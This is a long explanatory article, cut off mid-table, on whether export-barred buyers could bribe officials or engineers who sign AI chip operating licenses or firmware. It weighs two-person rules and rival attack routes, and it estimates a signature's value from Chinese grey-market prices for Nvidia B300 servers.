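# Could a bribe buy an unauthorized AI chip license? The incentives facing insiders who sign

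## Chip licenses, signing keys and the two-person rule

AI chips are the processors that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the most capable ones. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted their export to China through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. Smugglers have still moved restricted chips into China, and BIS knows little about what happens to a chip after its sale. Tim Fist, a former engineer who works on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that the bureau had no idea which chips to investigate once they were overseas.

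Some researchers, and at least one member of Congress, have therefore proposed putting part of the enforcement inside the chip. The chip would run only while it held a valid, digitally signed license, or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) would limit what it can do. No such licensing system is in force as of December 2026. Under such a system, a small number of people could sign licenses, and a buyer barred by export rules would have a reason to pay them. Whether a bribe could succeed would depend on what the buyer stood to gain, what the signer stood to lose, and how many signers the system required.

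### Two kinds of license

An export license is a government's legal permission to ship controlled chips to a named buyer or country. In the United States, exporters apply to BIS. They cannot presume approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 AI chips for Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that American firms had requested, according to 24 Chasa's *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа за китайски компании*, a Bulgarian account of figures that a House committee released. It is unknown how many of those chips shipped.

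An export license governs the shipment but does not change the chip, which works as well for a smuggler as for the buyer named in the paperwork. On 30 November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped the servers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips that reportedly turned up in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia about a year earlier (*Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, Korea JoongAng Daily).

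A chip license is a signed digital file that lets a particular chip run for a set amount of use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the idea "operating licenses." A security module on the chip would block operation unless the owner kept renewing a license key, much as some commercial software stops when a subscription lapses. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the key and could tie it to the terms of the export license. If the owner moved the chips to a forbidden country and the regulator found out, the issuer would stop renewing the key and the chips would stop working.

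### How the chip would check its license

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version of this idea that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. The mechanism goes by the name offline licensing, because the chip checks a file in its own memory and needs no connection to the regulator. Each file holds the identity number of one chip, a license number, and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The regulator's signature covers all three. The chip then goes through this sequence:

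1. When it starts up, or when its last allowance runs out, the chip looks for a license in its permanent memory.
2. It compares the identity number in the file with its own. It also checks that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature is the regulator's.
3. If no file passes, the chip reports that it has no license and does no computing until a valid one arrives.
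4. If a file passes, the chip permanently records the license number, so that nobody can use the same file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. Each clock cycle lowers the meter. At zero the chip halts and looks for the next license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At an assumed clock speed of 1.5 billion cycles a second, it would last a little under eight days, so a year of continuous running would take about 47 such licenses. The regulator would choose the allowance. A smaller one would let it cut a chip off sooner, but would mean more paperwork for the owner and use more of the chip's protected memory, which may have room for only tens or hundreds of additional bits to record used licenses. In this simple version, the chip loses whatever remains of its allowance when the power goes off.

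These details determine what a buyer would get from a corrupt signature. A license for one chip is useless in another, so a buyer with ten thousand smuggled chips would need at least ten thousand licenses, and more when the allowances ran out. Yet the license doesn't specify an owner, place or purpose. If the regulator issued one in good faith for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, it would also work if that chip were in Shanghai. The test on the allowance is also loose. Petrie asks only that it be reasonable, and his example of an unreasonable allowance is a negative number. Unless the firmware set a ceiling, a signer could grant years of use in a single license. A low ceiling would make each signature less valuable to a buyer, but everyone else would have to renew more often.

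### Signatures, secure boot and rollback protection

A digital signature depends on a pair of very large numbers, called the private key and the public key. The regulator keeps the private key secret, while the public key is stored in the firmware of every chip. Software combines the private key with a license file to produce the signature, a short string of data, and the chip uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. If anyone changes even one digit of the allowance in the file, the check fails. There is no practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

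A valid signature proves only that someone applied the private key to exactly this file. It does not show that the license application was honest or that the official who approved it acted freely, so the chip would accept a license signed for a bribe just as it would a lawful one.

Secure boot applies the same test to firmware. The chipmaker signs each version with its own private key, and a component on the circuit board or in the chip checks that signature before the chip may start. Without this check, an owner could install firmware that doesn't require a license. Firmware from before the licensing scheme would still pass, because it also bears the chipmaker's genuine signature. Rollback protection blocks this older firmware by using a counter in the chip that sets the oldest version allowed and can only go up. Petrie proposes that the factory advance the counter on new chips and that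 owners advance it on old ones, then prove the change through attestation, a signed report that the chip produces about its own state.

Much of this technology is already in use. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100, a data-center chip from the generation before Blackwell. The brief lists secure boot, rollback protection and a means of revoking keys. Nvidia also restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its processors in 2021. Petrie thinks a license check would probably be simpler to build than that restriction, since the chip would not have to detect what type of work it was doing. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years for hardware that could resist an attacker with physical access to the chip.

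Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat a firmware-only design, though he expects them to need costly equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. Hardware improvements make such attacks harder, and a buyer who can no longer bypass the licensing this way has more reason to bribe someone who holds a signing key.

### Who would sign

In Petrie's design, the chipmaker signs firmware and a regulator signs chip licenses. He doesn't name the regulator, but he argues that chipmakers should probably not decide on licenses because they have a conflict of interest, since refusing a customer brings bad publicity. They could still deliver the approved files from their existing servers. CNAS leaves open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licenses.

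The power to sign firmware is stronger than the power to sign licenses. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so a person who can get new firmware signed could replace that key or leave out the license check. An unauthorized chip license works on one chip until the meter runs down. Limit-removing firmware, meaning validly signed chip software that omits a license check or a performance cap, would work on every chip of the model it was written for, need no renewal, and be hard for the chipmaker to recall.

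People are involved at several steps. The owner of a group of chips collects their identity numbers and sends them to the regulator, in the simplest case by email. An official decides whether this owner may use these chips, and someone then generates the license files and signs them with the key. At the chipmaker, engineers write and test a firmware version before someone approves its signature. A signing insider is any employee or official who can approve a license or a firmware signature. There would be few of them. The Business Times reports in *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* that Nvidia's whole trade compliance team is about three dozen of its 42,000 employees, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act, the tracking bill now before Congress, to create work for ten more people at BIS.

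Automation would shift this power without removing it. Petrie suggests that a chip without secure memory send a new request each time it starts, and that the regulator's system sign immediately if the chip is on a list of approved devices. No official would then look at individual signatures, so the person worth bribing would be whoever can add devices to the list.

Seven of the eight attacks Petrie describes concern the chip, its firmware, or the reuse and hoarding of licenses. The other concerns the keys. If the regulator's private key leaked, whoever obtained it could produce unlimited licenses for any chip until the chips received firmware with a different public key. A leak of the chipmaker's key would pose a similar danger, and Petrie adds that somebody might get an employee to introduce a hidden weakness or create an altered version of the firmware. He does not discuss how much it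 might cost to bribe such an employee.

A buyer who obtains a stolen signing key no longer needs the insider, whereas a buyer who pays for one approval gets only the files or firmware it covers and must return to the insider for anything else. A well-run signing office would keep the key in a device that uses it to sign without revealing it, so an insider could sell approvals but not the key.

### The two-person rule

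Petrie would guard against a leaked regulator key by requiring more than one signature on a license. The rule could require several regulators to sign, or a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. This spreads the power across organizations, and possibly across countries. He points out that the choice depends on who is responsible for AI chips as well as on the technology.

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to approve an act before it can be done. The rule can operate within a single office, so it is easier to adopt than an agreement among regulators, but the two approvers may then be colleagues who share a manager.

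How the office enforces the two-person rule matters as much as how many people must approve a license. In the strictest form, the firmware contains two public keys and the chip requires a signature matching each, so neither key holder can produce a working license alone. Alternatively, the office keeps one key in a locked device that signs only after two people have entered their credentials. The chip then receives a single signature and cannot check how many people approved it, and an administrator who can reset the device or appoint new approvers may be able to bypass the second person. The weakest form is a written procedure with no technical enforcement. In all three forms, the second approval adds little if the second person approves whatever the first one sends without checking it.

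The rule would also have to cover both license signing and firmware signing. If a regulator required two approvals for every license but one engineer at the chipmaker could get firmware signed without a second approval, a buyer would bribe that engineer instead.

### What exists in December 2026

The measure closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. She wrote that the Act will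 direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

When Eastland wrote, the negotiators had not released the text of the defense bill, though people familiar with the talks expected it within days and told her that the changes were minimal. Earlier versions suggest what it contains. One draft before the House Rules Committee listed acceptable mechanisms, including on-site audits, company certifications and ping-based location checks, which estimate a chip's distance from how long a signal takes. The list was open-ended and its definition included firmware, so the draft neither required nor ruled out a license check. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, summarizing an interview in MIT Technology Review, the Act would let officials know where chips are but give them no power to switch off the ones that smugglers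 have diverted.

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, has the same limit. It began in December 2025 as optional software that data-center operators could install to monitor their chips and estimate their location from communication delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use it, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. The software now covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot by itself identify smuggled chips, according to TechCrunch, as quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily. An insider might be paid to falsify the records, but chips don't need this system's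 approval to run.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, has proposed rules that would create such an approval. Before the Act was introduced, he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to keep them from starting up without a proper license. Reuters noted that the license requirement would be technically more complex than checking location, but Foster said it was time to begin discussing both. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. The bill would require a license to operate an advanced processor, and the processor would have to verify the license before it could connect. This short description leaves open whether the processor would check a stored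 file like Petrie's or query a server live. Foster has not said publicly who would sign the licenses or how many people would have to approve them, and the cost of corrupting the system would depend heavily on both.

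## Three views on whether a bribe could succeed

No chip licensing system is in force, so there is no record of anyone trying to corrupt one. People who have worked on related systems would disagree about whether a bribe could succeed. Some argue that a single key that controls so many machines is itself a weakness, and their reasoning implies that someone would eventually offer its keeper a large enough bribe. Designers of chip licensing rely on several independent approvers and short-lived licenses to protect the key. Other writers describe routes that may cost a buyer less than bribing an insider, such as smuggling, tampering with the chips, or pressure from a government.

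Matching people to these positions takes some inference. Nvidia objected to remote shutdown, and the cryptographers discussed below objected to government access to encrypted messages. The engineers wrote mainly about stolen keys and attacks on hardware. None of them estimates the cost of bribing a signing insider.

### The key as a single point of failure

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia issued a public statement in 2025 after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its processors. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* reported in August 2025 that David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the statement. A kill switch is a built-in control that can disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches.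 No Spyware*, Reber called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and said they create single points of failure, meaning parts whose failure compromises everything else. He argued that good security has several layers, so that no one weakness can bring a system down. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

Reber worries about someone turning off chips that hospitals and air-traffic controllers depend on. A corrupt signature would instead turn on chips that should stay off. He never mentions bribery, but his argument also applies to it, because in both cases one authority controls every chip and anyone who gains its cooperation can use that control. A signing insider's salary would stay the same whether a signature unlocked ten chips or a hundred thousand, but the signature would be worth more to the buyer with each chip it unlocked.

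Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this case. Transformer reported that the company feared losing overseas customers' trust and, as a result, market share. Nvidia also already has a single point of failure, since someone there can approve firmware that would run on all its processors. A licensing rule would make that approval more valuable to a barred buyer.

Cryptographers made the argument about insiders more directly in a dispute over key escrow, where a trusted keeper stores a copy of the keys to people's encrypted messages so that the police can read them when the law allows. The US government's Clipper Chip, introduced in 1993, worked this way. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) examined what all such plans had in common. Its eleven authors included Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent public-key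 cryptography, the method behind digital signatures.

They expected some keepers to abuse their position, out of "ideology, greed, or the threat of blackmail," and saw no reason to think that escrow agents would be more trustworthy than other people in sensitive jobs. Collecting many keys in one place would also create targets valuable enough to justify the cost and risk of an attack. If an agent relied on a single key for everything, that key would become a global point of failure, and using it to answer each request would expose it further. All eleven returned to the subject with four more colleagues in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), after law enforcement agencies had again asked for access to encrypted data.

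The comparison with chip licenses is imperfect. In the 1998 paper, Abelson and colleagues distinguished escrow agents from certification authorities, which vouch for the owner of a public key. The direct damage from a leak of a certification authority's private key is that someone can forge its certificates, whereas a leak of an escrow agent's key may expose every user's secrets. An office that signs chip licenses resembles a certification authority, because its key doesn't open anyone's messages. The office can also retire a key as soon as the chips have its replacement, while escrow agents must guard old keys for years because those keys still open old messages. But a buyer who had trained an AI model on illegally licensed chips would keep the model after the key changed.

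The escrow argument gives a good reason to expect attempts to obtain a signing key. It doesn't establish that a bribe would work, since the cryptographers never compared the key's value with the amount its keeper would demand.

### Several approvers and short licenses

Designers of chip licensing accept that the key would be valuable, so they propose dividing it. Petrie's earlier firmware design allowed for several regulators to sign each license. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) moved the license check from firmware into the chip's circuits, where it would be harder to bypass. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control something the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block would generate a random number and require a license issued for that number. The license would add to the block's allowance, which would run down with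 use and return to zero when the chip lost power.

This would make a corrupt arrangement harder to run. A buyer couldn't collect licenses before the blocks requested them. Unless the insider granted a very large allowance, the buyer would need more signatures for as long as the chips ran, and each one would give someone another chance to notice.

Petrie suggests several protections against theft of the authorization key. One is a quorum, a minimum number of independent parties who must cooperate to use the key. He would also keep keys in locked signing devices and use different keys for different batches of chips. With a quorum, a buyer would have to bribe more people. Separate keys would reduce what each bribe could buy, particularly if smugglers had gathered chips from many shipments and therefore from several batches. But this requires different people to control the different keys, because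 if the same two officials could use all of them, a buyer would still need to bribe only those two.

Records would add another risk for the insider. Each license identifies the chip it is for, so an auditor could compare the list of signed licenses with sales records or with the chips inspectors find in a data center. Abelson and colleagues oppose escrow, but their rule for signers is useful here: each should have a separate key, even where several people may approve the same message, because otherwise nobody can audit who approved what. The insider would have little to fear from these records if nobody outside the office read them.

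The volume of licenses is a more serious difficulty. To estimate how often a random number might repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security blocks each, and two licenses per block per day. That comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. No pair of officials could review that many, so software would have to sign licenses automatically for chips on an approved list. A buyer might then need corrupt help only once, to get the chips listed, and the software would renew their licenses until someone removed them from the list. Short licenses seem to protect against bribery in large part because the buyer would have to keep paying the insider, but automatic renewal would remove that need. Short licenses would still let the regulator cut the chips off quickly once it discovered the fraud.

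Abelson and colleagues had seen a similar problem in key escrow. US rules at the time required escrow agents to answer government requests within two hours, at any time of day, which Abelson and colleagues thought was too little time for careful checking. They agreed that splitting a key reduces the danger, but wrote that it would also at least double the agents' costs and that the system for reassembling the key would be a new point of attack.

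Proposals to divide authority among governments are at a much earlier stage. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI chips on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative." He gave the lowest rating to schemes in which several parties must approve an AI training run cryptographically, which he compared to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys, or what should happen when one of them doesn't respond. The rating is little evidence of whether a simpler arrangement would work, such as two officials sharing a signing device in one office. But a scheme of any size has to plan for missing signatories, and allowing approval without them can make bribery easier. If six of nine regulators are enough, the buyer doesn't have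 to bribe the three most honest ones.

Petrie's work supports the claim that bribery would be difficult, but he does not make that claim himself. His paper excludes how authorities decide on licenses from its scope, and its list of attacks on the licensing office includes deleted keys, stolen keys and cut communications, but not bribed approvers. The main attacker he considers is a secret project with, for example, $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. One percent of that budget would be $10 million, or $1,000 a chip for 10,000 chips. An attacker with that much money might well try to bribe the approvers before attacking the hardware.

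### Cheaper routes than a bribe

A buyer would have no reason to bribe anyone if a cheaper method worked. Ansari thinks it is misleading to call a chip simply "tamper-proof" or not, so he sorts attackers by their resources.

| Attacker | Attacks within reach | What the defense should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding license costs or reporting rules | Flaws in the license check; altered firmware where secure boot is weak | Make cheating cost more than complying |
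| Well-funded groups outside government, in permissive countries | Measuring a chip's power use or emissions to extract secrets; voltage disturbances that corrupt the license check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| States with specialized semiconductor laboratories | Editing circuits; opening and probing chips; hidden flaws inserted during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

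This ranking covers attacks on chips and does not include bribed signers. Ansari comes closest when he repeats earlier researchers' warning that corrupt policymakers could misuse tools such as chip registries. We have to infer where a bribe would rank from each attacker's other options. A company that found a flaw in the license check would not need an insider. A state could slip a flaw into an entire production run, but it would probably need help from someone at the factory or design firm, so it might end up bribing that person instead of a signer.

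Well-funded groups outside government may have the most reason to pay a signer. Ansari expects them to attack selected chips rather than work at industrial scale, and he thinks it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. A valid license would get such a group past every security block without any laboratory work. Physical attack would therefore be a cheap alternative to bribery for someone with ten chips, but for someone with ten thousand it would be cheap only if the method could be repeated quickly.

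Ansari and Petrie disagree about how likely that is. Petrie allows fewer than 40,000 transistors for each security block and expects that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks on every chip. Ansari thinks this allowance is tight once engineers add protection against voltage disturbances and power measurements, judging by the overhead of such protection in smartcards and payment terminals. Nobody has manufactured the blocks or tested them against physical attack, so the price of such an attack is unknown. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that need more research.

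Smuggling is the obvious alternative today, since a smuggled chip works without anyone's signature. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Chip licenses would break this method. To keep the chips running, smugglers would have to file false license applications, as Petrie noted in his firmware paper. The shell company would have to stay in business after the sale and keep persuading the regulator that the chips were still in Malaysia.

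Such fraud may still be cheaper than a bribe, and it also has the advantage that the official who approves the application is honest and has nothing to report. It would work best against a regulator that relied on paperwork. Inspections or location checks would make it harder and give the buyer more reason to look for an official willing to ignore the results.

Political decisions could make corruption unnecessary. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, which it might not do for much longer. The Commerce Department has since approved large numbers of AI chips for Chinese companies. A company that can get an export license has little reason to buy an unauthorized chip license, although it may still want chips that the government refuses to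 approve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China, partly because of smuggling and partly because AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware. If so, an unauthorized chip license is also worth less.

Governments can also demand what a private buyer would have to pay for. After the San Bernardino terrorist attack, the FBI wanted to unlock an attacker's iPhone, which would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity policy, told Congress that a court had ordered Apple to create an update removing this protection (*Testimony for House Judiciary Committee Hearing on "The Encryption Tightrope"*, 2016). The order closely resembles a demand for firmware that removes a chip's limits, since the FBI wanted the manufacturer itself to supply software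 without a safeguard. Landau urged Congress to weigh the intelligence from one phone against the risk to all the others, according to WPI's *Landau Testifies Before Congressional Hearing on Encryption and Security* (2016).

The Apple order shows that a state may openly seek such software from a company under its own jurisdiction. It is weaker evidence about a Chinese buyer and an American signer, because China cannot send Nvidia an American court order and would need some other leverage over the company or the signer. Dividing approval among several countries would make it harder for any one government to authorize chips alone, but each government would still have legal power over its own signers.

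### The four questions that divide them

A bribe is possible only if some payment is both enough for the insider and worthwhile for the buyer. The buyer's limit is the lower of two amounts, the value of the signature and the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same computing power:

insider's price ≤ the smaller of (value of the signature, cost of the best alternative)

The monetary value of an unauthorized signature to its buyer depends on how many restricted chips the buyer already has and how long the signature would keep them running. Reber and the cryptographers reason about a key that controls everything, but a week's licenses for one batch of chips would be worth far less than firmware that removes the limits.

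A buyer with a cheaper alternative may not offer a large bribe, even if the chips are worth far more. If a front company can obtain genuine licenses for $1 million (an assumed figure), the buyer has no financial reason to pay an insider $10 million. The bribe a buyer would offer therefore depends largely on how well the regulator checks applications and whether anyone finds a physical attack that works on thousands of chips.

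The reservation bribe is the smallest payment that would leave an insider no worse off for accepting. A bribe worth many times a year's salary may still be too small, because the insider also risks prison and the loss of a career. Some people would refuse any sum, while others might help for little or nothing if they sympathized with the buyer's country or feared blackmail.

Petrie's billion-dollar project could afford a second $10 million payment if two people had to be bribed instead of one. The greater obstacle may be approach risk, the chance that a person offered a bribe reports it. If each of two signers had an assumed 30 percent chance of reporting the offer, independently of the other, there would be a 49 percent chance that neither reported it, compared with 70 percent for a single signer. Two close colleagues might not decide independently, which would change the 49 percent figure.

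## What an unauthorized license would be worth

Nobody sells unauthorized chip licenses, so their value has to be estimated from other prices, such as those of restricted chips. Traders in China offer Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that American rules bar from the Chinese market. The grey-market premium is the chip's price in China minus its price where it is sold lawfully. It shows roughly how much extra Chinese buyers will pay for a chip that the export rules deny them. That makes it a first estimate of the prize, which is the money value of an unauthorized signature to its buyer.

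### The price of a B300 server in China

Traders usually quote a price for a server with eight B300s, which was about 4 million yuan in late 2025. On 30 April 2026 Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters that the price had nearly doubled to about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, as a crackdown on smuggling cut supply. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the Reuters report, their sources linked the shortage to the American prosecution in March of a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker that works with Nvidia. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, reports that by June the Financial Times had found a price of more than 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

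Over the next six months the price almost tripled. A Shenzhen trader surnamed Wu told The Washington Post in late November that a B300 server had cost $2 million two months earlier, according to *WP*, The Insider's Russian summary of the article. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a price of $2.8 million on 9 November. In early December the South China Morning Post reported that the price had held at around 22 million yuan for a few weeks, up from about 15 million a few months before. Freedom Bunker, a website that carried a commentary on that report, converted this to $3 million, but it is nearly $3.3 million at the official rate of 6.7052 yuan to the dollar in Xinhua's *Chinese yuan strengthens to 6.7052 against USD Thursday* (2026).

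The table subtracts an American server price from each Chinese one and divides by eight. The American prices for late 2025 and April 2026 come from Reuters' sources. The later rows assume the April price still holds.

| Date | Server price in China | Server price in the US | Premium per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($589,000) | $500,000 | $11,000 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | $56,000 |
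| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $550,000 (assumed) | $69,000 |
| About September 2026 | $2 million | $550,000 (assumed) | $181,000 |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | $550,000 (assumed) | $281,000 |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3–3.3 million) | $550,000 (assumed) | $306,000–341,000 |

These are mostly asking prices, and some of the offers may be false. The New York Post could not verify the online listings it found at $3 million to $3.4 million, and people in the trade warned that many sellers might be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. One broker flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen to follow up an offer of B300s and found 40 to 50 middlemen waiting in a lobby, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美打擊晶片走私導致價格飆漲 輝達設備在中國喊價300萬美元*. The same report quotes a trader, who has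 an obvious interest in predicting higher prices, as expecting $4.5 million a server within two months.

A bank loan offers somewhat better evidence. Freedom Bunker reports that Bloomberg traced a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips to a data center in Shanghai, where a local company had pledged it as collateral for a $14 million loan. The loan works out to about $194,000 per chip. Banks usually lend less than they expect the collateral to sell for, so the loan is consistent with a resale price well above the American price. The comparison is rough because the rack is a different product from the eight-chip server and includes other processors and networking equipment.

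### Two American prices

The premium also depends on the lawful price, and reports of that price conflict. Two of Reuters' sources put an eight-chip B300 server at about $550,000 in the United States in April. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave The Washington Post an estimate of $500,000 to $600,000. The South China Morning Post cited listings at $770,000 to $1.2 million, depending on which company built the server. Thubron gives the lowest figure, about $400,000.

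Part of the gap may exist because the $550,000 figure came from people in the industry, who may know what large customers pay after discounts, while the higher prices came from third-party listings. Two servers with the same eight chips can also differ in memory, storage and networking.

In April the choice of baseline would have mattered a great deal. A Chinese price of $1 million leaves a premium of $56,000 per chip over a $550,000 server, but no premium at all over a $1.2 million one. By December even the highest American price left a large premium:

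- **Low estimate:** ($3.0 million − $1.2 million) ÷ 8 = $225,000 per chip
- **High estimate:** ($3.4 million − $0.5 million) ÷ 8 = $362,500 per chip

The high estimate uses $3.4 million, the top price The Washington Post heard in Shenzhen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Leaving aside Thubron's lower figure, a range of $225,000 to $360,000 therefore covers the uncertainty about the Chinese price and the disagreement about the American one.

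Part of this premium pays smugglers for freight and for the risk of prison. A license would let the chip run but wouldn't get it across a border, so a buyer who still had to smuggle the chip would value the signature at the premium minus the cost of smuggling. Nvidia also refuses to service diverted servers, and an unauthorized signature wouldn't change that. The premium is best read as the most a signature could save someone who hasn't yet bought the chip.

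### What the buyer already owns

The value of a signature depends on what the buyer could do without it. For permission that never expires:

value of the signature = price of a working chip in China − value of the same chip without the signature

With a signer's help, a buyer who has no chips yet could pay the lawful price, between $62,500 and $150,000 per chip on the estimates above, for a chip that costs $375,000 or more in China. A license that makes a new purchase usable is therefore worth the premium the buyer avoids, $225,000 to $360,000 per chip, before subtracting the cost of getting the chip into the country.

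A buyer with a chip stranded in a Chinese data center when its last license runs out would pay more. The buyer has already spent the purchase money, and a locked chip may be worth little except as parts, so a permanent license would be worth nearly the full local price of a working chip. That price is $375,000 if the server costs $3 million, or about $410,000 if the server's price is taken as 22 million yuan and converted at the official rate.

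The owner might instead sell the locked chip to a company abroad that could get a lawful license for it. If the chip sold for the full American price, the unauthorized license would again be worth only the premium. But a regulator that had cut off a chip for being in the wrong country might refuse to license it for a new owner, so the resale price would probably be low.

Enforcement would create these buyers, because each time a regulator stopped renewing licenses for a group of diverted chips, their owner would gain a strong reason to pay a signer. The effect would be limited at first, because the B300s now in China run without licenses, and a regulator could lock only chips with the license check built in or installed.

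An unauthorized license for an older chip would be worth less. Servers built around the A100, which Nvidia introduced more than five years ago, sell for as much as 600,000 yuan, or $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. If such a server holds eight chips, unlocking one A100 would be worth about $10,000 at most, even though prices have roughly tripled since late 2025.

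### What a few days of use would be worth

A license that expires gives the buyer the use of a working chip only for a limited time, so the market price for it is what it costs to rent the chip for that time.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At an assumed 1.8 billion cycles a second, it would last:

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 556,000 seconds ≈ 154 hours ≈ 6.4 days

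Renting a B300 in the United States cost $7.19 an hour in late November, down from $7.72 in October, according to Liquid Compute's tracker, as quoted by Freedom Bunker. The license would therefore be worth 154 hours × $7.19, or about $1,100. If the chip ran at 1.5 billion cycles a second, the license would last longer and be worth about $1,330. A year's use would be worth the same at either speed.

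The next table applies these figures to an assumed 10,000 chips, enough for 1,250 servers.

| What the signatures allow | Value per chip | Value for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 days of use | $1,100 | $11 million |
| One year of use | $63,000 | $630 million |
| Permanent use of chips still to be bought | $225,000–360,000 | $2.3–3.6 billion |
| Permanent use of locked chips already in China | $375,000–410,000 | $3.8–4.1 billion |

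The range is wide because the signatures allow very different amounts of use. A signer whose licenses last 6.4 days can sell $11 million of computing at a time. If the allowance had no ceiling, the same person could sell a year of computing at once, or enough for the chip's whole working life.

The American rental price of a B300 is an imperfect measure of what an hour on the chip is worth in China. The price also covers electricity, a building and staff, which the owner of a locked chip would have to pay for separately. Electricity would make little difference, costing 20 cents an hour, assuming each chip and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. A license would also put the building and the rest of the server back to use, since they would sit idle while the chips were locked.

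The larger problem is that American rental rates are probably too low to show what the chips are worth in China. Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million, the Chinese price of one eight-chip B300 server, would rent eight B300s in the United States for about 52,000 hours, or roughly six years of continuous use, which is probably longer than the chips' useful life. Chinese companies would hardly pay so much if they could rent at the American rate. The server price works out to $375,000 per chip. If a chip ran continuously for an assumed four years, its purchase price alone would be $10.70 per hour.

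Chinese rents are harder to establish. The Standard reported that in April they had risen as high as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. If that rent was for a whole server, it comes to about $4.85 per chip-hour at December's exchange rate. Server prices have since tripled. Assuming rents rose in proportion, they would now be about $15 per chip-hour. One reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 rents in China had gone up nearly 10 percent since mid-November.

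Other American prices are also above $7.19. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. SpaceX reportedly cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

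| Rent per chip-hour | Basis | 6.4 days, 10,000 chips | One year, 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
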